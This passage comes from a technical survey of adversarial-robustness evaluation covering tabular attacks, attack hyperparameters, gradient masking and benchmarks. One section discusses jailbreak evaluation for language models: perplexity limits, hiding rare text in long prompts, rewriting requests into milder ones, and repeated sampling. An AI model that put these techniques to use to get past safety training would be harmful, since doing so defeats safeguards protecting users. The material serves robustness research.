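| Open accounts / total | 0.40 | 0.55 | 1.20 | 0.625 |
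| Penalty | 0 | 5 + 2 + 0.65 = 7.65 | 5 + 2 + 0 = 7 | 0 |

The repair recalculates the ratio from its parts. Simonetto and colleagues use this kind of step because an optimiser rarely satisfies an equality exactly. Repair works only for rules that define one column as a formula of others. The two other violations therefore remain, and the search has to remove them by following the penalty. Repair can also push the row beyond its distance budget, and moving the row back can break the equality again, so the final check has to test both the distance and the rules on the same saved row.

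The penalty adds up violations measured in different units. A term that is off by five months adds 5, while a ratio that is badly wrong adds only 0.65, and a rule about income in dollars could outweigh both. Scaling the columns or giving each rule its own weight would fix this. The choice between two terms is a harder problem for a gradient attack. Moving from 36 to 60 months requires passing through 48, where the penalty reaches 12, so the attack will tend to stay at 36 even if a 60-month loan would fool the model.

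A checker that requires a penalty of exactly zero can also reject genuine rows when a program stores numbers with limited precision. If 10 of 11 accounts are open and the file records the ratio as 0.91, the penalty is about 0.0009, so the row fails. Running the checker on the unaltered data first reveals such errors, because every real row should pass.

### How often attacks find a feasible row

Four of the attacks that Simonetto and colleagues compare account for relations between columns. CPGD is a version of PGD that subtracts the penalties from the loss. CAPGD adds automatic step sizes, momentum, a second start from a random point and an improved repair step. MOEVA uses no gradients and instead evolves a population of rows towards misclassification, a small change and few violations. CAA runs CAPGD first, then runs MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD failed.

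In the table, robust accuracy is measured only on the class an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing links or rejected loans. All attacks have an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and an infeasible output counts as a failed attack. The network names refer to published designs for tabular data.

| Task and network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing links, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% |
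| Credit, RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Credit, STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Botnet traffic, RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

An evaluator who used only CPGD would have concluded that all four networks were robust. CAA nearly led to the same mistake on botnet traffic, which has 360 rules. In the 2023 experiments, Simonetto and colleagues doubled the number of generations in MOEVA's search, and accuracy on that network fell from 94.0% to 24.1%. Doubling the number of offspring as well lowered it to 1.0%.

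Much of CAPGD's 81-point gain over CPGD depends on how the researchers ran CPGD, the older attack. The 2024 paper reports that CAPGD lowers accuracy by up to 81 points more than earlier gradient attacks, which is the gap between 91.9% and 10.9% in the first row. But the 2023 version reports 21.8% for CPGD on the same dataset and architecture, with the same budget and the same accuracy before the attack. On credit data with RLN, CPGD went from 1.9% in the 2023 version to 68.3% in the 2024 one. The 2023 formula scales each gradient to a fixed length and the 2024 formula does not, which could explain the change, as could a different repair step.

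*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) extended the comparison to more than 200 models, some of them trained on attacked or synthetic rows. Among models with ordinary training, it found no relation between robustness to attacks that ignore the rules and to attacks that respect them, so ranking these models under the first kind of attack does not predict their ranking under the second. As with images, the direction of the error depends on whether the evaluator counts infeasible rows as successes or as failures.

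A model can look strong against PGD when infeasible rows count as failed attacks. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) counts them this way in its valid success rates. PGD scored 0% on credit data, although other attacks found feasible successes there, and between 1.0% and 32.8% on four other datasets from computer networks and water plants. In the 2023 experiments by Simonetto and colleagues, attackers who built their rows on a substitute model without knowing the rules never succeeded.

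Nishad and colleagues' attack, CAPx, looks for the smallest feasible change. It gives each rule its own weight, which it raises only when the row breaks that rule. (CAPX, with a capital X, is a different attack in the same paper that looks for one change that works on many rows at once.) With a small search budget, CAPx fooled the credit model on 45.2% of rows and MOEVA on 19.4%. With more iterations, and a population ten times as large for MOEVA, CAPx reached 56.6% and MOEVA 69.4%. MOEVA then took about six times as long per iteration, so which attack looks better depends on whether the evaluator limits iterations or time.

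Evaluators should also count how many rows satisfy all the rules together. The 2023 paper lists how often MOEVA's outputs met each of nine credit rules and concludes that they mostly did. The average across the nine rules is about 82%, but the outputs met one rule in only 8.2% of cases, so at most 8.2% of the rows could have been feasible. These figures can't describe MOEVA's final outputs against the network with ordinary training, because MOEVA found feasible successes there for almost four fifths of the rows. They may come from another network or from a stage before repair.

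The rule set is part of the threat model, and small differences in it are easy to miss. TabularBench lists the credit data with 28 columns and 9 relations in its main table, but 47 columns and 10 relations in the appendix. Publishing the rules as code would remove doubt about which ones were used.

### Rules learned from the data

Writing 360 rules by hand is slow, and experts may miss some, so several groups learn them instead. Nishad and colleagues look for a weighted sum of columns that stays close to zero in every normal row. For example, if one column is always the sum of two others, weighting those two by 1 and their total by −1 gives zero. On data from a water-treatment plant, the learned sum averaged 0.0098 for normal readings and 0.1687 for abnormal ones. On the credit data, it averaged 0.0033 for both classes, and they used only hand-written rules for that dataset.

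Their test accepts a row if the sum is no more than one standard deviation above its average. If the sums follow a bell curve, about 16% of genuine rows will fail. The test also has no lower limit, so an attack can drive the sum far below zero and still pass. A two-sided limit that nearly all genuine rows satisfy would be better.

*Ripple Perturbations Through Structure* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents LCSA, an attack that learns a fuller description of how columns depend on one another. It trains ten models to work out which columns depend on which and to predict each column from the ones it depends on. A row scores high if its values differ from these predictions more than usual, and an altered row's score may exceed the original's by only a set amount. When the attack changes one column, it also shifts the dependent columns by the predicted amount. For instance, raising an applicant's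 income would also move the tax bracket.

LCSA increases its penalty weight while the row exceeds the limit. When Zhou and colleagues used a fixed weight instead, the share of adversarial examples that broke the learned limit rose from 1–4% to 25–31% across five datasets. A fixed λ has the same weakness in image attacks, as described earlier. At the end, LCSA keeps an example only if it fools the model and satisfies the limit after its category columns are converted back to whole categories.

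Artificial tables provide the clearest evidence, because Zhou and colleagues wrote the equations that generated them. On a table with four columns in a chain of dependence, CAPGD cut accuracy to 8.3% and LCSA to 13.9%. CAPGD would rank as the stronger attack on accuracy alone, but its rows departed from the true equations by 1.59 on average, compared with 0.14 for LCSA.

Results on real data are harder to interpret because an attack's output counted as a success only if it met the limit that LCSA had learned and optimised for. LCSA left the lowest accuracy in 45 of 50 comparisons. MOEVA, as published, does not optimise for that limit. TabTransformer's robust accuracy against MOEVA on phishing links was 54.1% in this evaluation, compared with 18.2% in the 2024 paper by Simonetto and colleagues. The learned limit may have rejected implausible rows that the hand-written rules accepted, or it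 may have rejected plausible ones. Scoring every attack under both sets of rules would show how much of LCSA's lead comes from the definition of success.

A row can meet a learned limit and still look anomalous. Zhou and colleagues trained a standard anomaly detector on normal data and ran it on the successful adversarial examples. It flagged 19.4% of LCSA's phishing examples and 52.9% of its botnet examples, the lowest rates of any attack they tested. A deployed system with such a detector would still catch about half of the botnet examples.

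Some limits apply to a whole dataset. Particle physicists compare simulated and real collisions by the distribution of each quantity and the correlations between quantities. *Shapes are not enough* (Bechtle, Flek and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that keeps both nearly unchanged across the test set while altering individual events. On a Higgs boson detection task, it changed the classifier's answer for 89% of events on average over ten runs. A per-example violation rate makes no sense for such a limit, so the evaluator has to test the finished set as a whole, and test it again if any events are later removed.

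### Prompts to language models

An attack on a chatbot's safety training, often called a jailbreak, tries to get a response that the model should refuse. Many of these attacks set no limit on the prompt. An image attack needs a limit because a large change could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and "dog" would then be the correct label. A harmful response is harmful however the attacker worded the request, so a jailbreak can succeed without keeping the prompt close to an original.

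Without a shared limit, success rates from different attacks measure different threats. Some attacks use an optimiser to find a string of characters that no person would write, which a simple filter might catch. Others use a second language model to rewrite the request in fluent prose. The attacks also differ greatly in how much computation they use.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) proposed a common limit in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a model that predicts each word, or piece of a word, from those before it. An n-gram model gets its probabilities by counting short sequences in a large collection of text, here about a trillion word pieces. If it considers pairs, the perplexity of a text with n pairs is

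$$\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_{i-1})\Big)^{-1/n}$$

Four pairs with a probability of 0.1 each give a perplexity of 10. If one of them has a probability of one in ten million instead, the perplexity rises to 316. But if that rare pair is among 39 ordinary ones, the perplexity is only 14, so an attacker could hide a strange passage in a long prompt. Measuring perplexity over short stretches of text and applying the limit to the highest value prevents this.

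The threshold serves the same purpose as ε. An evaluator can set it using ordinary prompts, for instance so that 999 out of 1,000 pass. Counting pairs has an advantage over computing perplexity with a large language model, because the limit does not depend on any particular model and anyone can look up which pairs made a prompt fail.

Boreiko and colleagues adapted popular attacks to search within the limit, which is a fairer test than discarding their unlikely prompts afterwards. Success rates against recent safety-trained models were lower than earlier papers had reported. Attacks that optimise the text directly still did better than those that use a language model to rewrite it, so their earlier success did not depend entirely on gibberish. The successful prompts relied on pairs that are rare or absent in ordinary text.

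A perplexity limit does not constrain meaning, however. A rewriting attack can turn the original request into a milder one, which the model may then answer because it has no reason to refuse. Morris and colleagues found the same problem with meaning in synonym attacks. The evaluator has to judge the response against the original request, not the rewritten prompt.

Even with the prompts fixed, the reported rate depends on the rest of the evaluation. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) trace noise and bias through four stages: choosing the requests, optimising the attack, generating responses and judging them. They argue that these problems can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly.

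- **Few requests.** With 100 requests and a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. An attack that scores 58% may be no better than one that scores 50%.
- **Several responses.** If each response to a prompt has a 10% chance of being harmful, the evaluator records a 10% success rate from one response per prompt. Drawing 25 responses and counting any harmful one as a success gives 93%.
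- **An imperfect judge.** Evaluators often use another language model to decide which responses are harmful. If an attack really succeeds on 2% of requests and the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, the measured rate is about 7%, even if the judge misses nothing.

The second case is a matter of definition, since an attacker who can ask 25 times is a real threat. But the number of attempts should then be part of the threat model, and every attack in the comparison should get the same number. The third error is similar to counting infeasible images as successes, and it matters most for strong defences, where false alarms can outnumber real successes. People can check a sample of the flagged responses to estimate how many are false alarms, and a sample of the rest to find harmful responses that the judge missed.

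## Setting the attack's hyperparameters

An attack can stay within every limit and still search badly. The evaluator has to choose its hyperparameters before running it: the step size, the number of steps, the starting point and the loss function. If these are poorly chosen, the attack misses permitted changes that would fool the model, and the feasibility check does not detect the problem.

### Step size

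In ℓ∞ PGD, a pixel can move from its starting value by at most the step size times the number of steps. *QShield* (Azimi, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) audited image classifiers that combine an ordinary network with a small simulated quantum circuit. It first used the default settings of public attack libraries, in which PGD takes ten steps of 2/255. On MNIST, the perturbation limit ε was 32/255, or 32 grey levels, but these steps could move a pixel by at most 20. A pixel that started at random 30 levels below its original value could therefore rise only to 10 levels below it. For every pixel to be able to reach either limit from any starting value, the steps must add up to at least 2ε.

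Steps can also be too long. On CIFAR-10, the same audit used an ε of 2/255, equal to the length of a single step. An attack that starts from the original image can then change a pixel only by −2, 0 or +2 levels. If the most damaging change is +1, the pixel alternates between 0 and +2.

If the steps are too short, the loss is usually still rising when the attack ends, and the largest change may stay below ε. If they are too long, the loss goes up and down without settling.

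Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, measured how much badly chosen hyperparameters weaken an attack. When the learning rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which sets its step size, was off by a factor of ten from the best value, the results were almost 50% worse. Larger errors made the attack fail completely. PGD was less sensitive, but it also performed much worse when its steps were too small.

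Most of the best attacks in AttackBench scale the gradient to a fixed length or keep only its sign, so that the size of the gradient doesn't affect the size of the step. Cinà and colleagues also found that none of the attacks that ranked first used a fixed step size. Starting with long steps gets an attack close to a good point quickly, and shortening them later lets it get closer without overshooting. A fixed step can still do well, since PGD, which normally uses one, came fourth under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

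### When to stop

Liang and colleagues ran two attacks from the AutoAttack package, APGD and FAB, well past their default limit of 100 iterations and recorded when each found its best point. FAB is a minimum-norm attack that repeatedly approximates the class boundary by a flat surface. The runs lasted up to 500 iterations on 88 CIFAR-10 images and up to 1,000 on 85 ImageNet-100 images. The best point often came after the 100th iteration, and its timing varied widely from image to image. Even 500 or 1,000 iterations may have been too few for some images.

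These histograms show when the best point was found, but not how much it improved on earlier ones. If a fixed-budget attack fools the model at step 60, it has succeeded whether its loss peaks at step 90 or step 450. APGD also spreads its step-size reductions over its iteration limit, so it tends to peak later when the limit is higher. Late improvements matter more for FAB, because each one shortens the reported distance. Liang and colleagues allowed their own solver, PWCF, 400 iterations for fixed-budget problems and 4,000 for minimum-norm ones.

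An evaluator can double the step limit and count how many more images the model misclassifies. The evaluator can also record the step at which the model first misclassifies each image. If many of these first misclassifications occur in the last few steps, the attack stopped too early.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, kept such records for three small networks that classify pictures of clothing. One was trained normally, and the other two were trained on attacked images, with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. Each attack ran PGD for 20 steps of size ε/4. The average loss curves of the two defended networks looked similar, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, although their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably show how robust a network is, and that the step at which the network first fails separates the networks better.

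However, the comparison mixes two budgets. The loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks' robust accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, but the large contrast appears only at ε = 0.2. Networks that are about equally robust at the tested budget would be expected to have similar curves, so the study does not show that loss curves are uninformative.

At the first step, successive gradients pointed in similar directions on the ε = 0.1 network (an average cosine similarity of 0.758) but much less so on the ε = 0.2 network (0.198). The relative step size was the same for both networks, so this kind of zigzagging does not necessarily mean that the step size is bad.

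### Restarts and starting points

A restart runs the attack again from another random point, and the image counts as fooled if any run succeeds. Brendel and colleagues tested the value of repetition by running attacks with several hyperparameter settings and five repetitions per image. Using only one setting with five repetitions reduced performance by about 4%, while using one setting and one repetition reduced it by 15% to 19%. The results were similar for PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and Brendel and colleagues' own attack. If one more restart still fools several new images, there have been too few restarts. Azimi and colleagues ran a check of this kind with eight additional attacks, some with restarts. These attacks lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, which suggests that the main set had found nearly all the adversarial examples it could.

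The search can start at the original image, at a random point within the budget, or at an image that the model already misclassifies. Brendel and colleagues' attack uses the third option, starting at the nearest image that the model puts in another class. It halves the distance between that image and the original up to ten times to find the class boundary, then follows the boundary towards the original. Brendel and colleagues expected gradients to be more reliable near the boundary. On the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues defended, its median ℓ2 change was 1.15, against 1.59 for DDN and 3.24 for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

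The same attack ranked near the bottom of AttackBench. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, the Foolbox library's version found an adversarial example at any distance for only 38.3% of the images. It made an average of 624 forward passes per image but only 36 backward passes. It probably spent most of the forward passes looking for starting points and often found none. An attack without a distance limit should succeed on almost every image, so a rate far below 100% is a clear sign of a bad setup.

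### The loss

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss nearly vanishes when the model is confident in the correct class. If that class's logit exceeds the runner-up's by 20 and the other logits are much lower, the gradient is about two billionths the size of the margin loss's gradient, so an attack that multiplies the raw gradient by a step size barely changes the input. The margin loss avoids this problem, but its gradient grows with the scale of the logits, so a step size that suits one network may be far too large for another.

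A third loss, the difference of logits ratio or DLR, removes the scale. Write $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ for the highest and third-highest scores:

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The earlier cat picture had scores of 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0, which give a DLR loss of −0.5/3 = −0.17. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change this value. The denominator has to use the third-highest score because, with the second-highest, the ratio would stay at −1 while the model was right, and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

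The effect of the loss is hard to measure. Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*, ran the FMN attack on nine defended CIFAR-10 networks with different losses, optimisers and step-size schedules. Average robust accuracy was between 64% and 68% with the margin loss, close to AutoAttack's 64%, and between 83% and 96% with cross-entropy. These figures probably come from a small sample, since every FMN result for a single network is a multiple of two percentage points.

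The loss cannot be the only cause of this gap, and much of it was probably due to poor tuning. For one of the nine networks, Floris and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 86% with cross-entropy, gradient descent and a cosine schedule. *HO-FMN*, a later paper by largely the same team, reports 65.8% for the same combination on the same network, compared with 65.2% with DLR. By then the team had changed how the attack scales its gradients and searches for settings, and had enlarged the tuning sample.

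No single loss is strongest against every network. Azimi and colleagues found the margin and DLR losses much weaker than cross-entropy against their hybrid networks. Using only a margin-based loss would have overstated those networks' robustness. Attacking every image with two losses is therefore safer. If one succeeds on many images where the other fails, neither is enough alone.

### The penalty weight

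A badly chosen penalty weight λ usually shows in the attack's outputs. If the penalty is for exceeding ε, many perturbations still above ε at the end of the run suggest that λ is too small. Few successes, with perturbations well below ε, suggest that λ is too large.

Carlini and Wagner's attack instead puts the weight on misclassification. Too small a weight leads to failures, and too large a weight leads to larger changes to the input than necessary. If a search for the weight ends at the highest or lowest value allowed, the range is probably too narrow.

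### AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare attacks under equal conditions. They collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six public libraries and from the original authors' code. They ran them all on the full CIFAR-10 test set against five networks, and a smaller selection on 5,000 ImageNet images against four. With few exceptions, each implementation kept its default settings. Each could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, forward and backward combined, so an attack that needs one of each per step could run for 1,000 steps.

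A wrapper around the model enforces this limit without changing the attack's code. It counts the passes, and after the 2,000th it returns the correct class and a zero gradient, so the search can make no more progress. It also keeps the best adversarial example found so far, so an attack isn't penalized for returning a worse one.

Fixed-budget attacks need an ε, so AttackBench searches for the smallest one at which they succeed. Under ℓ1 it starts at ε = 10, doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success. Once one ε has failed and another has succeeded, it narrows the range between them by bisection. It splits the 2,000 passes across ten runs, so each run gets about 100 steps.

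The score is the optimality index, which compares one attack's robustness curve with the best curve from all attacks together. For each image, the reference curve uses the shortest distance that any attack found. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the smallest ε at which this curve reaches zero, $\rho(0)$ the model's clean accuracy, and $A$ and $A^*$ the areas up to $\varepsilon_0$ under the attack's curve and the reference curve. The index for one model is

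$$\xi = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

An attack scores 1 if it matches the shortest distance on every image and 0 if it finds no adversarial example within $\varepsilon_0$. Its overall score is the average over the models.

The area under a curve is the average distance, with distances above $\varepsilon_0$ counted as $\varepsilon_0$. Suppose a model classifies three images correctly, and the shortest known distances are 1, 2 and 3, so $\varepsilon_0$ is 3 and $A^*$ is 2. An attack that finds distances of 1, 3 and 5 has an area of (1 + 3 + 3)/3 = 2.33, and its index is (3 − 2.33)/(3 − 2) = 0.67.

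The index depends heavily on the hardest image, because that image sets $\varepsilon_0$. If the shortest distance for the third image were 30 instead of 3, and the attack found 1, 3 and 50, its index would be 0.98, although its result on the second image is no better than before. An attack can therefore score near 1 despite sizeable errors on ordinary images. The index also compares an attack only with the best one tested, so a stronger new attack can lower the scores of existing ones.

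On CIFAR-10, the highest-scoring attacks were σ-zero under ℓ0 (98.4%), PDPGD under ℓ1 (93.2%), DDN under ℓ2 (92.9%) and, under ℓ∞, a version of APGD that tries several target classes (97.6%). No attack reached 100%, so each missed some smaller perturbations that another attack found. Attacks given the same number of passes also differed in running time. Under ℓ1 on ImageNet, APGD scored 98.0% and PDPGD 97.3%, but APGD took about three times as long.

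The gaps between versions of the same attack were often larger than the gaps between attacks. The table gives three cases, all for APGD.

| Distance and data | Stronger version | Weaker version | Difference in default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, CIFAR-10 | Original code, 90.9% | ART library, about 26% | One random start against five |
| ℓ2, ImageNet | AdvLib library, 95.9% | Original code, 36.2% | DLR against cross-entropy |
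| ℓ∞, ImageNet | AdvLib library, 97.0% | Original code, 39.1% | DLR against cross-entropy |

Cinà and colleagues attribute the first gap to the restarts. Five runs of 100 steps at a single ε use 1,000 passes, so the search can try only two values of ε before it reaches the limit of 2,000. The same five starts would help if ε were fixed and every run had enough passes. The restarts may not explain the whole gap, because the ART version used only 1,176 passes per image on average, so at least two fifths of the images must have finished below the limit.

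The evidence that the loss caused the ImageNet gaps is weaker. The two versions of APGD performed about equally well on CIFAR-10, under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The paper's table of top attacks also shows similar results for both versions of ℓ2 APGD on ImageNet, which contradicts the 36.2% in the text. Rerunning the original code with the DLR loss would show how much the loss contributes to the gaps.

The number of experiments is also inconsistent. The paper gives a total of 815, but its subtotals add up to 650, with 510 for CIFAR-10 (102 implementations on five models) and 140 for ImageNet (35 on four). This does not change any score, but it is unclear what the other 165 experiments were.

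Because AttackBench uses default settings, it mostly measures what someone gets by downloading an attack and running it. Carlini and Wagner's attack was one exception. Most versions allow 10,000 steps for each of several penalty weights, so Cinà and colleagues had to fit the whole search into 2,000 passes. Its ℓ∞ version then scored 62.5%, among the five lowest on CIFAR-10. That score is a fair result for a small budget but a poor guide to what the attack can do with a full search. In a 2025 follow-up, Cinà and colleagues advise evaluators to audit an implementation before relying on it. Comparing its default loss, restarts and step count with those in the original code is a good start.

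### Automatic tuning

An optimiser can also choose the settings. *HO-FMN* does this for FMN under ℓ∞. It combines three losses (margin, cross-entropy and DLR) with four ways of taking steps, and tries 32 sets of values for each of the twelve configurations. The first eight sets are spread evenly over the permitted ranges. The other 24 come from a statistical model that predicts which values will give the smallest median change. *HO-FMN* tunes on 4,096 CIFAR-10 images and tests the result on 1,000 others.

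Compared with FMN's default settings, the configuration that did best in tuning lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points on nine CIFAR-10 models and by 1.9 to 2.6 points on three ImageNet models. Most of the best configurations on CIFAR-10 used the DLR loss, while those for two of the three ImageNet models used the margin loss.

Some of the best configurations use values at the edge of the permitted range. Five of the 27 best configurations on CIFAR-10 have the smallest step size allowed, 8/255. On one ImageNet model, the best configuration has the largest step size allowed, 10, and the highest momentum allowed. Either the results hardly depend on these values or a wider range would have given a stronger attack.

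Tuning one configuration took 263 seconds on the team's test setup, while a single run of the attack on 128 images took 7.5 seconds. The added time is modest when the same settings are then used on thousands of images, but the tuning has to be repeated for each model.

### Why settings have to fit the defence

Two studies from 2026 show what can happen when evaluators use the same attack settings for every model. Azimi and colleagues compared their hybrid networks with an ordinary network using a library's default settings, and the hybrids looked more robust in 94 of 96 comparisons. They then ran attacks with 100 steps instead of ten, using several loss functions. Because the hybrids' outputs are slightly random, they also averaged gradients over 10 or 30 passes and tried adversarial examples made on copies of the networks without the randomness. For each image, they kept the most damaging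 result. The table shows how much higher the hybrids' average robust accuracy was than the ordinary network's.

| Dataset | Lead under 10-step APGD | Lead under all attacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.4 points | 2.7 points |
| OrganAMNIST (CT scans) | 8.5 points | 3.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.4 points | 7.2 points |

Most of the additional successes came from the longer attacks. Averaging the gradients raised PGD's success rate by at most 2.6 points. The evaluation used 30 attacks on the hybrids and 11 on the ordinary network, because several attacks make sense only against a random model. The hybrids' remaining measured lead is therefore more likely to be too small than too large. An ordinary network trained with the same random noise on its inputs was equally robust, so the lead did not come from the quantum circuit.

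Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, studied agents that learn by trial and error to control simulated robots. The attackers, which are also trained models, alter what the agent observes, within an ℓ∞ budget, so that it earns as little reward as possible. The researchers tried 432 combinations of attacker settings against each of six defences and listed the strongest 5% for each, about 22 combinations. The lists had little in common, so an evaluator who tuned the attacker on one defence and reused the settings on the others would probably have overestimated how robust those were.

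Some of the mismatch may be chance, because training an attacker twice with the same settings can give different results. Repeated runs against the same defence would show how much. Even so, the finding is a good reason to repeat the hyperparameter search for each defence. Earlier studies tried far fewer attackers, for example 30 or 50.

The average over all attackers can mislead as well. In one comparison of five agents, the agent with the best mean and median failed badly against some attackers. Andam and colleagues recommend using the lowest reward, or the average reward against the most damaging few per cent of attackers.

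Their search took about 8,300 processor-hours per simulated environment for the six defences. They also tested whether random samples of 7 to 56 combinations would work as well as the full grid, using another type of attacker and one defence. Larger samples came closer to the strongest attack, but none produced a stronger one than the full grid did.

### When tuning misleads

Someone who wants to know how robust a model is should tune the attack as thoroughly as their resources allow. But tuning causes problems when the results are used to claim that one attack or defence is better than another.

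A new attack may outperform older ones only because researchers tuned it and left the others at their default settings. Tuning alone improved FMN by 2 to 4 points, and a learning rate that is off by a factor of ten can halve the performance of Carlini and Wagner's attack. These effects are as large as many published improvements. Brendel and colleagues therefore tuned the older attacks too, with up to 96 settings for Carlini and Wagner's attack and five repetitions of each. Their attack still won nearly every comparison, which is much more convincing than a win over attacks at default settings.

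Choosing settings on the test images is a subtler problem. *HO-FMN* tuned its attack on separate images, but then ran the three best configurations on the test images and counted a win over APGD if any of them did better. This gave it wins on seven of nine CIFAR-10 models. The configuration ranked first in tuning won on only four, by 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.4 points on 1,000 images, tied on one and lost on four. If two equally strong attacks disagree on 4% of the images, chance alone produces differences of about 0.6 points. APGD also benefited from selection on the test images, because its result for each model was the better of two losses. These results suggest that the two attacks are about equally strong on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet results are less affected by selection, because the paper reports only the first-ranked configuration, which beat APGD on all three models.

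Defences can benefit in the same way. Andam and colleagues chose each defence's training settings partly by how well it withstood the full set of attacks they later reported. If they treated every defence alike, the ranking may still be fair, but the scores are probably somewhat higher than they would be against new attacks.

Papers often report only an attack's number of steps, which can hide differences in computation. An attack with 20 steps and two restarts makes 120 forward and backward passes, three times as many as one with 20 steps and no restarts. Some attacks also compute two gradients per step or search for a penalty weight internally. *HO-FMN* reports that it traces a whole robustness curve in about 5 seconds, compared with about 20 for APGD. The 5 seconds exclude 263 seconds of tuning, although the tuning time matters less as the number of images grows.

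None of this applies when an evaluator runs many configurations on one model and keeps the best feasible example for each image. Suppose two configurations each fool the model on 60 of 100 images, and 50 of those images are the same. Together they fool it on 70, so 30% is a valid upper bound on its robust accuracy. The bound holds even though the evaluator selected results on the test images, because each of the 70 successes is a real counterexample. The combined figure doesn't show which configuration is better, and a comparison between models is fair only if the search is equally thorough for each.

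When a model's outputs are random, enough attempts will produce an error by chance, just as repeated sampling can eventually draw a harmful response from a chatbot. Azimi and colleagues therefore classified each attacked image 20 times and averaged the results. For any model, the evaluator should also report how much computation the search used. Testing 32 sets of hyperparameter values for 200 steps each, with a forward and a backward pass per step, takes 12,800 passes per image.

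## Finding out whether an attack has failed

An attack with well-chosen settings can still fail because the model's gradients don't help it find adversarial examples, a problem called gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A larger change to a mid-grey pixel might still flip the rounded value and change the model's answer. Random outputs, very bumpy losses and numerical errors can also mask gradients, often without the designers intending it.

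To tell a masked model from a robust one, the evaluator needs tests that a working attack would pass on either.

### Comparisons that must come out right

Carlini and colleagues recommend several such tests, each based on something the attacker is certainly able to do.

An attack's success rate must not fall as ε grows. Every change permitted at 4/255 is also permitted at 8/255, so if an attack fools the model on 50 images at the smaller budget and 45 at the larger one, it has failed at the larger budget on at least five images that it fooled the model on at the smaller one. The evaluator should check for this before combining results from different budgets. The final figure should count successes from smaller budgets, but the success rate can then never fall, which hides the failure.

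With no limit on the change, the attack success rate must reach 100%, because the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Some finite budgets also rule out high accuracy. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, for example, lets the attacker make every image the same flat grey, so robust accuracy can't exceed 10% with ten equally common classes. On MNIST, the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9, so the median robustness radius can't be above 9. Carlini and colleagues advise extending the robustness curve until accuracy reaches zero.

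An attack with many steps should do at least as well as a single-step attack, because it could start with the same move and keep it if no later step improved on it. If it does worse, the evaluator can plot the loss against the step number for a single image. A loss that keeps getting worse for the attacker suggests that the steps are too long or the gradient is misleading.

An attacker who can compute gradients can also ignore them, so gradient attacks should do at least as well as attacks that use only the model's answers, adversarial examples made on a similar undefended model, or random noise. For the noise test, Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random samples on each of about a hundred images. The results should be compared image by image. Suppose a gradient attack fools the model on 70 images and a gradient-free attack fools it on 40. The gradient attack looks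 stronger, but if it failed on 15 of those 40, the model is probably masking its gradients.

Gradient-free attacks can fail too, especially on models with random outputs. For such models, the evaluator can fix the random numbers and attack again. If the attack still fails, Carlini and colleagues think the attack itself is probably not working.

They also warn against using their full checklist as a pass/fail test for defences. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues have held up well without satisfying all of them.

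### DeepSec

In *DEEPSEC*, Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) built one platform to compare many attacks and defences. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, Carlini (2019) then checked some of the results against other implementations and earlier papers. The table gives success rates on MNIST. The three ℓ∞ attacks have a budget of 0.3, while JSMA changes a limited number of pixels.

| Attack | DeepSec | Comparison | Where the comparison comes from |
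|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step of size ε) | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's reimplementation, on DeepSec's model |
| BIM (PGD without a random start) | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier work |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier work |
| JSMA | 76% | 95% | The official code in the CleverHans library |

Random variation between runs can't explain the FGSM gap. Carlini ran DeepSec's own FGSM code 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. DeepSec's 30.4% fits that distribution, but 66% is almost five standard deviations above the average. With this much spread, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 9.6 points, so DeepSec's tables, which have no error bars, can't support ranking attacks that are ten points apart. If each run used 1,000 images, random choice of images alone would produce a standard deviation of only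 about 1.5 points, so something else must have varied between runs.

DeepSec's results also failed the test of increasing budgets. On MNIST, attacks were less likely to succeed with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. With a budget of 0.6, an attacker can turn any image flat grey, or even into a faint version of any other image with pixel values between 0.4 and 0.6, so attacks should have succeeded almost every time.

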